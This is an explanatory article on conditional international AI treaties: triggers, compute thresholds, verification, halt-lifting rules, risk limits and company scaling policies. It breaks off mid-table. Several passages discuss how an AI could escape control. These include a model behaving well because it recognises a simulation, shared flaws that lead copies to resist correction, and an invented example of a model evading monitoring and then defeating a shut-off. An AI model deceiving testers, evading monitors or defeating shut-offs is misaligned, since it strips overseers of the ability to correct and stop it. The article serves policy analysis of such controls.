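# Criticisms of conditional AI treaties from pause advocates and from opponents of regulation

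## How a conditional AI treaty works and who objects to it

A conditional AI treaty is a proposed international agreement that would let AI development continue until an agreed sign of danger appears, and would then require its members to stop training the most advanced systems. Until that sign appears, the obligation is dormant, so signing the treaty does not stop any development. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a treaty of this kind in TIME in 2024. As of early December 2026, no government has signed one.

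Pause advocates and opponents of regulation both criticize conditional AI treaties. Pause advocates want governments to agree to stop or sharply limit advanced training now, without waiting for a further sign. Opponents of regulation reject binding limits on AI development, or at least international ones.

Both camps argue about frontier training, the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A conditional treaty mainly guards against loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones, comes up often in the dispute because it could shorten the time between a warning and loss of control.

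### The parts of the treaty

A conditional AI treaty needs a trigger (the finding that activates the duty to halt), a trigger body (the institution that makes the finding), the halt itself, a way of checking compliance, and a rule for lifting the halt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals for AI agreements and recommends provisions for a conditional one, covering all of these elements except the rule for lifting the halt.

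The trigger in their design starts from a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation above which rules apply, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and regulators can count chips more easily than they can track research ideas. Earlier proposals for international agreements set the threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Regulators would have to keep revising it, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

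Crossing the threshold brings in public testers, who run capability evaluations at intervals while development continues. These evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it can deceive people, attack computer networks or copy itself to other machines. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and risk management. The public testers may also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below an accepted limit. The trigger is a conclusion by the public testers that the model poses an unacceptable risk.

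Scholefield and colleagues chose a network of national AI safety institutes as the trigger body. These institutes are the government testing bodies that Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have set up. However, the most thorough tests need access to a model's inner workings, which a government may allow only its own institute. The American institute would then test American models, and the other members would have to accept its results. When they wrote, China had no official national institute, but several Chinese institutions together did similar work.

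The institutes judge whether a model is too dangerous, but governments have to enforce the halt. Under the 2025 provisions, members pause development of only the model judged too dangerous, which leaves every rival developer free to continue. The 2024 version would have them halt all potentially unsafe training within their borders.

Members would check on each other mainly by tracking AI chips. Cloud companies would report how much computation their customers use, customs and financial records would show where hardware goes, satellites and energy data would reveal large data centres, and inspectors would visit. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible method and devices built into the chips as the least feasible, because the devices need more research.

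Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor. Joe Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and it covers all forms of restraint on AI, conditional or not. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a cheat with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader who had paused in a little over two years, and a cheat with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. The calculation suggests that a halt would work for only a limited time if members policed it through chips alone.

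How a halt would end has received little attention. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly regulate how one dissatisfied member may leave. Finke was writing about a treaty that caps training from its first day, but the same problem would arise under a conditional treaty as soon as its trigger was met.

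The candidates for a lifting rule all have faults. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it isn't tied to whether the danger has passed, and companies could spend the interval preparing to race again. An expert judgement that safety research has advanced far enough would be a better guide to the danger, but governments may not want to be bound by it. Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would run for five years while a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing it. If the members cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw at four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as a country outside the treaty catching up.

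Carlsmith raises another problem with letting development restart. An international body would have to read a safety case full of trade secrets before approving the next step, and if some of its staff came from China, the US government would assume that the Chinese government had obtained those secrets. A national regulator avoids this problem because it can keep one company's methods secret from another.

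### Between a pause now and no treaty

Carlsmith distinguishes three abilities that safe AI development depends on. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

In those terms, a conditional treaty makes capability restraint depend on risk evaluation. Members hold back only after evaluators find danger, and they hope to use the time for safety progress. Carlsmith supports something close to this, called "building the brakes", which means giving governments the option to stop if stronger evidence comes in.

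Pause advocates want restraint without conditions. PauseAI, a campaign group, calls for a global pause by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, a little below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Enforcement would be much the same as under a conditional treaty, since somebody would still have to count chips and inspect data centres. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), who argues for such a halt, acknowledges how hard verification would be. Doubts about cheating therefore count against both kinds of treaty, but only a conditional treaty also needs somebody to recognise when the danger has arrived.

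With no treaty, restraint depends on national law and on what companies choose to do. PauseAI and the proponents of a conditional treaty agree that this may not be enough, because a country or company that stops alone risks losing its position to one that does not. Carlsmith illustrates the point with invented numbers. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing lowers the risk if the rival is also racing, but adds 40 percentage points if the rival holds back. Two governments that believed those figures would each want to stop if the other did, so an agreement could hold without either acting against its own interest. Carlsmith concedes that a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would race anyway.

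### When to halt

Every treaty with a trigger faces the same decision. Let p be the chance that continuing leads to catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of halting. Continuing carries an expected loss of p times L. The members should halt when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

If L is 1,000 times C, they should halt once p passes 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

Some pause advocates hold that p is already far above any sensible limit, so the condition for halting has been met and waiting for a trigger only adds risk. Others hold that nobody can measure p in time. Opponents of regulation say that p is low and that proponents understate C, the cost of halting, which includes delayed medicines, lost growth and whatever a country gives up to a rival that keeps going. Understating C matters as much as overstating p. If halting costs twenty times what the example assumes, L is only 50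 times C and the limit on p rises from 0.1% to 2%. If nobody can ever lift the halt, C becomes the cost of doing without the technology for good.

The simple rule also assumes that a halt removes all of the risk, when it may only reduce it. If the chance of catastrophe after the halt is r, the benefit of the halt is (p − r) × L, which should be compared with C. A high p therefore does not justify a long halt by itself; the risk also has to fall during the halt.

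Carlsmith makes a rough estimate of how much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would end both, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, judged by the survival of civilisation, or about 1 point, judged by the lives of people now living. Carlsmith thinks this would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted only people alive today and found that even an ideal slowdown should last a few years at most.

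By the same reasoning, the halt should end when the disadvantages of another year would outweigh the reduction in risk. This standard is looser than formal proof of safety, which some advocates of restraint ask for and Carlsmith considers too strict. It is also harder for a group of governments to apply, since they would have to agree on two uncertain numbers every year.

A trigger body can make two kinds of error. In a missed alarm, it lets training continue and a catastrophe causes harm L. In a false alarm, it halts training that would have been safe, causing harm C. If L is 1,000 times C, one missed alarm does as much harm as 1,000 false ones. A body that halted training whenever p was just above 0.1% would therefore be following the rule correctly, but about 999 out of 1,000 such halts would stop training that would not have led to catastrophe. The companies it stopped would see it as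 far too cautious. This is a problem for proponents because members might leave the treaty after two or three such halts, long before one that would have prevented a catastrophe.

Capability evaluations cannot currently settle a question this fine. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British institute itself has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Results can change with the wording of the questions, and no one can list in advance every way a model might do harm, so tests can miss real dangers. They can also raise false alarms, for a different reason. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

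The kind of error that is more common depends largely on who carries the burden of proof. If the trigger body must demonstrate danger before it can stop a company, it will miss more real dangers, whereas requiring the company to demonstrate safety before it can continue, as is usual in nuclear power, will lead to more false alarms.

### What governments have signed, and the four objections

Governments have signed treaties on AI, but for other purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first legally binding international treaty on AI, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that 29 countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to establish an intergovernmental body for cooperation on AI.

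The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a halt, have gone no further than talks. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a system for notifying each other of incidents, but reached no binding agreement. In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). That agreement limits the use of AI but not its training. Six American companies signed an accord with the White House on September 29, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments.

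Critics have had no conditional AI treaty in force to examine. Much of what they have written is about related measures, such as company safety policies, national bills and plans to slow AI development, and an objection that is sound against one of those may not hold against a treaty.

Pause advocates object that the agreed sign of danger will come too late, when a halt can no longer prevent the harm or the systems are too advanced for anyone to stop. They also object that a promise to stop later lets the companies and governments that sign present themselves as responsible while they keep racing.

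Opponents of regulation object that the trigger body could come under the control of the firms it is meant to judge, or could become so cautious that it halts useful work on weak evidence. They also object that the treaty is a ban that has yet to take effect, since its members prepare in advance everything needed to stop AI and need only one finding to put it into effect.

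## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed in 2024 and 2025

Otto Barten, the director of the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME on November 15, 2024, ten days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Four months later, Barten and two co-authors expanded the article into a paper with a list of provisions. Neither text specifies the point at which members would have to halt.

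### Why Barten did not ask for a pause now

Barten started from doubts about alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that fit human values. Alignment had progressed much more slowly than AI itself, and nobody had settled which values to aim for. Even success might not be enough, because one friendly system does not necessarily stop somebody else from building a hostile one. In the comments on *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), his announcement of the later paper, he added that if a treaty stopped people from building unsafe systems at all, survival would no longer depend on alignment or on whether friendly systems could fend off hostile ones.

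This reasoning could also support the immediate global pause that PauseAI was already asking for. Barten replied that many people found such a pause politically unpalatable. He said the missing pieces of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with human-like cognition) might take a long time to find, and the technology could do a lot of good in the meantime. He quoted Yann LeCun, then the head of AI at Meta, who compared the debate about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920".

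But Barten also thought it was too risky for governments to wait. Another breakthrough as big as the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might bring AGI within a few months of training. Governments could hardly negotiate a treaty that quickly, so he wanted them to sign one in advance and halt only when they had to.

The claim that a pause is unpalatable is better supported for governments than for voters. PauseAI cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans support a pause, yet no government has agreed to one. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. That would count against both PauseAI's plan and Barten's, since his treaty is useful only if governments sign it before the crisis. He asks less of governments than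 PauseAI does, but it is unclear whether they would agree even to that without a crisis.

Barten hoped that Trump's circle would help, and named Elon Musk and Ivanka Trump among those who saw the danger. He reposted the article the same day on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024). One reader objected that the Trumps' views came largely from people who want America to build AGI before China does, which is the race that a treaty should prevent. Barten did not disagree, but he thought that knowing how powerful AGI could be is often a first step towards worrying about it. He granted that this knowledge might also increase the risk in other ways.

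### What members would agree to, and what they could still build

Barten based his proposal on if-then commitments, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in *Science* earlier in 2024. These commitments take effect when an AI system shows a stated capability. He wanted governments, including at least the United States and China, to make them by treaty and act on them once AI came too close to loss of control. He expected the most powerful countries, once they had signed, to check on each other out of self-interest and to make sure that nobody built uncontrollable AI elsewhere.

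The treaty would leave most AI unaffected. Barten judged every system of 2024 to be far below the dangerous level, and he exempted narrow, single-task systems, such as those for climate modelling or drug discovery, however good they became. Companies could also develop more general systems if they could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, "say, 0.002% per year".

That last permission is hard to reconcile with the rest of the design, because the duty to halt begins when somebody finds danger, whereas the permission depends on a company showing safety. Barten did not say whether companies would need the permission as soon as the treaty took effect or only after the trigger. Requiring it only after the trigger fits a conditional treaty better, with the 0.002% limit as an exception to the halt. Requiring it earlier would mean that the treaty restricts general-purpose AI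 from the start.

### The provisions of the 2025 paper

The paper by Scholefield and colleagues gives no number for the compute threshold. The institutes would set and revise it, and would decide which computation counts towards it. Some researchers count only the initial training run, while others also include the computation used to refine the model afterwards and to run it. The institutes could also add measures other than computation. Governments had not agreed on a figure either. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold for models with systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, whereas President Joe Biden's executive order on AI required reports only above 10^26. A company could not tell from the provisions whether they would cover its next model.

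Above the threshold, developers would face audits of their models, security and governance. The model audits would add red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) to the capability evaluations. Security audits would check how well a company protects its systems and premises, since anyone who stole a model could strip out its safety filters. Governance audits would cover risk management and "safety culture", a term from nuclear power, where international inspectors read a plant's procedures and interview its staff about their attitudes to risk.

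Under the provisions, only a finding about the model can trigger a pause. They specify no consequence for a company whose model seems harmless but whose security is poor. Security and governance audits therefore have no stated power to stop anything, even though they are the audits inspectors know how to do, thanks to long experience in other high-risk industries.

The paper also covers more dangers than the article did. A model could fail because of loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, so one that stayed under human control but helped criminals build a weapon might also lead to a pause. Ideally the treaty would apply to military as well as civilian models. It makes no exception for an international research laboratory, which several earlier proposals would have allowed to continue above the limit set for everyone else.

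Scholefield and colleagues favour offering countries trade advantages and a share in the benefits of AI to persuade them to join. They cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. When Barten announced the paper in *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), a commenter compared the task to getting large polluters to accept carbon limits, and said the leading AI powers had recently become less willing to accept binding commitments. The treaty cannot work without the two countries that already have most of AI's benefits, and a share in those benefits is worth least to them.

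The central provision does not make clear whether members must pause a model's development when the institutes doubt that it is safe, or only when they find that it is dangerous. Under the provision, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but members must pause its development if the institutes determine that it does. An institute could easily be unconvinced that a model is safe but unable to show that it is dangerous. This seems likely because the paper concedes that nobody yet knows how to design evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, let alone certify a system as safe. The institutes could therefore stop almost any advanced model if doubt is enough to require a pause, but a company could continue despite any amount of doubt if a positive finding of danger is needed.

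### Leaving the trigger to the institutes

The first objection to the treaty appeared 14 minutes after Barten posted the article on the forum. A user called harfe complained that it was clickbait to announce a solution and then leave safety institutes to work out the crucial details later. Barten replied that evening that TIME had chosen the title, "There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem", and he changed it on the repost. He conceded the substance of the objection, saying that he wanted to outline a solution and that others would have to fill in a lot, "including the crucial question of when to pause".

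He chose the institutes because they already knew how to test models and, as public bodies, were independent of the mostly private companies. Public bodies can still be captured, but that is a separate objection. He accepted that "how close is too close" would remain a hard question, but said somebody would have to answer it.

Scholefield and colleagues describe the framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the specifics to later protocols, as the 1994 climate convention did. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work they review, advise listing the intended protocols at the outset, with timelines for negotiating them. The 2025 provisions include no such timeline. Proponents can also point out that lawmakers have let officials revise compute thresholds, and that Biden's order let the commerce secretary do so. But the threshold in that order determined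 who had to file reports, and a government would want to know much more before it let somebody else decide when its largest companies must stop work.

Later research has not supplied the missing definition. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that the danger thresholds in company safety frameworks were still largely qualitative. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift", which refers to help with biological weapons, describes a real concern but is too vague for regulators to enforce consistently. The frameworks were voluntary, but the problem would be worse under a treaty because the American and Chinese institutes might interpret the same phrase differently.

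*Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, an essay about AI "red lines" in general, says that without a definition, people tend to argue about whether a line has been crossed after the model is already in use. They had expected everyone to notice when a dangerous capability appeared, and something to change. For pause advocates, this means that a treaty with an undefined trigger may never oblige anyone to halt. Opponents of regulation have the opposite worry, that a government that signs it has agreed to stop on terms it has not seen. Barten's reply on the forum does not address either concern.

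### Who should have to prove what

One way to make the trigger definite is to agree on tests that would prove danger. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, describes how existing tests fell far short of this. When the British institute gave models difficult biology questions, the models did as well as doctoral students who had an hour per question and internet access. The research group FutureHouse tested more than knowledge by asking models to find the fault in a failed laboratory procedure, and the models did much worse than researchers. Even if they had done well, sceptics could have said that a beginner would not know what to ask or could not handle the equipment.

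Whenever models passed a test, somebody could reasonably ask for a harder one. Righetti warned that models might match experts on all existing tests by 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify a costly measure such as a pause. The essay proposes working backwards from a trial that would change minds. Researchers would give people without training $50,000 each, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. If the AI group did much better, the danger would be hard to deny.

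Someone would still have to choose the pass mark, and Righetti admits not knowing whether a 5% success rate should alarm people or whether it would take 50%. The essay was about companies and biological weapons, and the design carries over poorly to loss of control. Researchers can substitute a mild virus for a deadly one, but it is much less clear what the harmless version of an AI system escaping human control would be. A system may also behave well in a simulation because it recognises that it is in one.

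Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, put the burden of proof on the developer instead. They criticise AI companies' voluntary policies, which they say presume that a model is safe until auditors show otherwise. They argue that this presumption should be reversed when the harm could be extinction, because by the time an auditor has proof it may be too late to act. Under their proposal, a company would have to demonstrate before training a large model that the risk was below an acceptable level. It might show that it understands how the system reaches conclusions, or that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative. Yet Miotti and Wasil admit that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety", and add that this is concerning.

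The disagreement is partly about politics. Righetti assumes that a government must justify costly restrictions to people who doubt the danger, and quotes the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Miotti and Wasil assume that whoever creates an extreme risk owes everyone else an explanation first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the same position as Miotti and Wasil but would have governments set the limits and check developers' claims. Barten's article likewise asks companies to show that the risk from general systems is below 0.002%. The 2025 provisions only allow the institutes to require safety cases.

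### What a limit of 0.002% a year would require

Barten described 0.002% as the safety threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors. The American goal quoted in a footnote to the 2025 paper is five times looser, at less than one case of reactor core damage in 10,000 years, or 0.01% a year.

Reactor practice cannot determine the right limit for AI in any case. Under the rule that members should halt when p > C / L, a limit of 0.002% is correct if losing control would be 50,000 times as bad as a year's halt. Suppose losing control would kill everyone now alive, about 8 billion people. The limit then treats a year's halt as equivalent to 160,000 deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if the halt delayed medicines that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, it would lead to 600,000 deaths and the limit should rise to 0.0075%. Counting future generations as well would make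 the limit much lower.

Whatever the limit, a developer would have to show that its system was below it. The simplest evidence is a long record without failures. If the yearly chance of failure is p, and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n system-years (one system running for one year counts as one) is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

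upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For p = 0.00002 (0.002%), n is 150,000, so a developer relying on experience alone would need about 150,000 system-years without a loss of control.

Other limits lead to similar figures. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) uses 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit on the chance of widespread loss of control, but gives no time period. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that in aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

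| Limit | Where it comes from | Failure-free experience needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | US goal for reactor core damage | 30,000 reactor-years |
| 0.002% a year | Barten's example for loss of control | 150,000 system-years |
| 0.001% | Wasil and colleagues' example for loss of control | 300,000 system-years, if the limit is yearly |
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour | US aviation | 3 billion flight-hours |

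Current tests of AI models are far from able to show that a model meets Barten's limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the largest with 2,100. If a model gave no harmful answers to those 2,100 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers would still be 0.14%, 70 times Barten's limit. That bound is also a rate per prompt, and nobody knows how to convert it into a yearly chance of losing control.

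A company could reach 150,000 system-years on paper by running 150,000 copies of one model for a year. But the copies would share the same flaws, so if one would resist correction in some unusual situation, the rest would too. The year might provide little more evidence about a shared flaw than a single trial. The record would also provide little evidence about the next model, which is the one the company wants permission to train.

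Developers can also spoil the evidence by tuning a system in advance to pass the test without failures, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers for much simpler systems. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which works out statistical limits on what AI agents can do in a given number of attempts, warns that such limits hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose seals had eroded on earlier flights without disaster. Feynman thought those flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion.

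The proof must therefore rest on argument, as it largely does in nuclear power. A fleet of 400 reactors would need 75 years without core damage to confirm the American goal from experience. Engineers instead list the chains of events that could cause an accident, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the estimates.

The same method might work for AI as follows, with invented numbers. A model has a 1 in 10 chance of trying to evade its operators in a given year, the monitoring misses 1 attempt in 100, and the emergency shut-off fails 1 time in 50. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 50,000, or 0.002%, which is exactly the limit. But the multiplication assumes that the shut-off is as likely to work against a model that has just evaded the monitoring as against any other. If every model that can evade the monitoring can also defeat the shut-off, the risk is 0.1%, fifty times the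 limit. Reactor engineers have the same problem when one flood disables two pumps, but a model, unlike a flood, might deliberately try to defeat the second safeguard.

### A ban, or false precision

Opponents of regulation can read the 0.002% limit as a ban. If companies may develop general systems only after a demonstration that even its supporters admit nobody can give, the permission is worthless. The institutes could block development just by remaining unconvinced, without formally forbidding anything. Because they also set the compute threshold, they could extend the requirement to smaller models without a new treaty.

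Pause advocates can object to the same figure as false precision. A company under pressure to continue could build a safety case from estimates like the invented ones above, arrive at 0.0019% and carry on training. The safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already used scores on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie, to measure the risk of loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear how a threshold on that benchmark would indicate that risk. The framework was a voluntary company policy, but a treaty that required a number without specifying how to derive it would invite the same problem.

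Whether the limit is impossible or easy to meet depends on how strictly the institutes judge the argument behind the number. Neither the article nor the paper discusses this in much detail.

Proponents have a fair answer to the charge that the treaty amounts to a ban, at least for weaker models. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first does not require 150,000 years of experience. A model that cannot plan over more than a few steps or copy itself to another machine will not escape human control, and tests can give good evidence of these limits. This argument weakens as models improve, so developers of the most capable ones would have to rely on the other three,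 for which there is much less evidence. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research into the inner workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

Proponents can respond to the charge of false precision by saying that a developer who has to argue for a number must also write down the assumptions behind it, which an institute can then challenge. In the invented example, the examiners would immediately question the claim that the shut-off works independently of the monitoring. A promise to avoid "unacceptable risk" contains no specific assumption for them to question. Proponents can add that 0.002% was only an example and that the 2025 paper dropped it, but harfe's complaint that nobody has said when to halt would then still apply. They also can't take a figure from existing law. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which is about AI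 in high-risk uses such as emergency response, reports that no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate is acceptable. It argues that the public should decide, because engineers and companies have no standing to do so alone.

The two positions on burden of proof are also easier to combine than they seem. Members could agree on rigorous tests before they sign, as Righetti recommends. If the tests clearly showed that a model lacked the dangerous abilities, its development could continue. If the model showed those abilities, development would have to stop until the developer produced a safety case that the institutes accepted, as Miotti and Wasil want. This would close the gap in the 2025 provisions, because an unconvinced institute would know which way to decide. It would not satisfy opponents of regulation, because nobody can yet write a safety case for the most capable models, and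 the halt would last until somebody could.

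## Company promises to stop, and the objection that they make racing respectable

No government has agreed to halt AI training when a sign of danger appears, but several AI companies have promised to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such promise in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Other developers later published their own policies. These policies are the longest trial so far of an obligation to stop that takes effect only when a sign of danger appears. The trial is imperfect because each company runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite its own promise.

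Pause advocates objected within weeks that a company's promise to stop later would make racing respectable now, whether or not the company kept it. Companies have since revised their promises several times, which provides some evidence about this objection.

### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment in a company policy requires the company to adopt a safety measure or stop if a model reaches a stated capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how Anthropic's first policy set capability levels and the protections each required. The policy's clause on stopping, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling (training larger models with more computation) outran its ability to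 follow the safety procedures.

Anthropic was to test its models every three months. If a model came close to the next level before the protections for that level were ready, the company would stop training more powerful ones until those protections were ready. The clause therefore included a rule for lifting the halt, which Barten's treaty lacks. However, Anthropic put off writing the criteria for its fourth level, where the most serious dangers would begin.

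OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. Only the Critical threshold could lead to something like the halt in a conditional treaty, and OpenAI decides whether the risks have been sufficiently reduced.

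The term "if-then commitment" became common in 2024. In the *Science* paper that Barten drew on, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked companies to make such commitments until regulation was ready, and said that governments should be prepared to halt development themselves. The day after the paper appeared, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. That September, Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted RSPs from the start and later joined Anthropic, argued in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that if-then commitments could reduce risk without slowing AI development unnecessarily.

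### The dispute in 2023

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the company's policy, wrote the best-known defence of the policies. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. He thought the call for a pause was too vague for a company or government to act on.

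Hubinger's plan depended on distinguishing two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and he thought researchers could already measure this reliably. A safety evaluation measures whether the model would try, which nobody knew how to test. Companies would begin with capability evaluations and openly leave a gap in their policies where the safety evaluations should go. Governments would then make the policies compulsory. By the time models might be able to take over, either researchers would understand them well enough to fill the gap, or scaling would stop until they did.

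Hubinger also made a political argument that applies to any dormant obligation. Companies and governments give up possible future profits more readily than current ones, so it is easier to get them to agree to strict conditions that only affect later models. He expected early successes to build influence for stronger measures, and thought governments would find it easy to act against the last 20% of companies once 80% had made commitments.

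Critics thought the policies would mislead people. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c, complained that they lacked basic parts of risk management and allowed "overselling while underdelivering". If a company could not rule out a 1% risk of extinction, he argued, "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name than "responsible scaling". He proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, complained that people who privately thought AI development should stop were publicly supporting softer measures. Holly Elmore, who was organising protests for a pause, objected that the policies took continued scaling for granted.

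Readers who commented on Hubinger's post made some of the most specific criticisms. One pointed out that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause had made a definite request for at least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The same reader worried that RSPs "legitimise" the assumption that the next round of scaling is safe enough to proceed without tests. Even a 1% chance of extinction from a tenfold increase in computation, the reader argued, would mean 80 million expected deaths among people who had no say in the matter. Another feared that governments would find the policies adequate when they were not, which would be worse than obviously inadequate policies. Hubinger shared that fear, and said it was one reason he wanted people to campaign for better policies.

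The two sides partly agreed. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, defended RSPs because he thought they made a pause more likely if protections were not ready in time, but he did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, described a pause that would also cover the manufacture of AI hardware, and thought it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or alternating between small advances and further pauses. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether voluntary promises would lead to binding rules or take their place.

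### What became of the promises

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) applied no matter what its rivals did. Karnofsky later said in an interview that RSPs were never meant as promises to pause regardless of everyone else. The company's own account in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contradicts this, describing the previous policy as a commitment to keep the risks from Anthropic's models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

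The exceptions for rivals' actions came in gradually. A later comment on Hubinger's post quotes the October 2024 version, in which Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the provision included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter.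 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the revision, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" anyway, partly because OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It now must delay development in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that the model is safe. Anthropic must then delay until it matches them.

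| Policy | If safeguards are not ready | Exception for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training | None |
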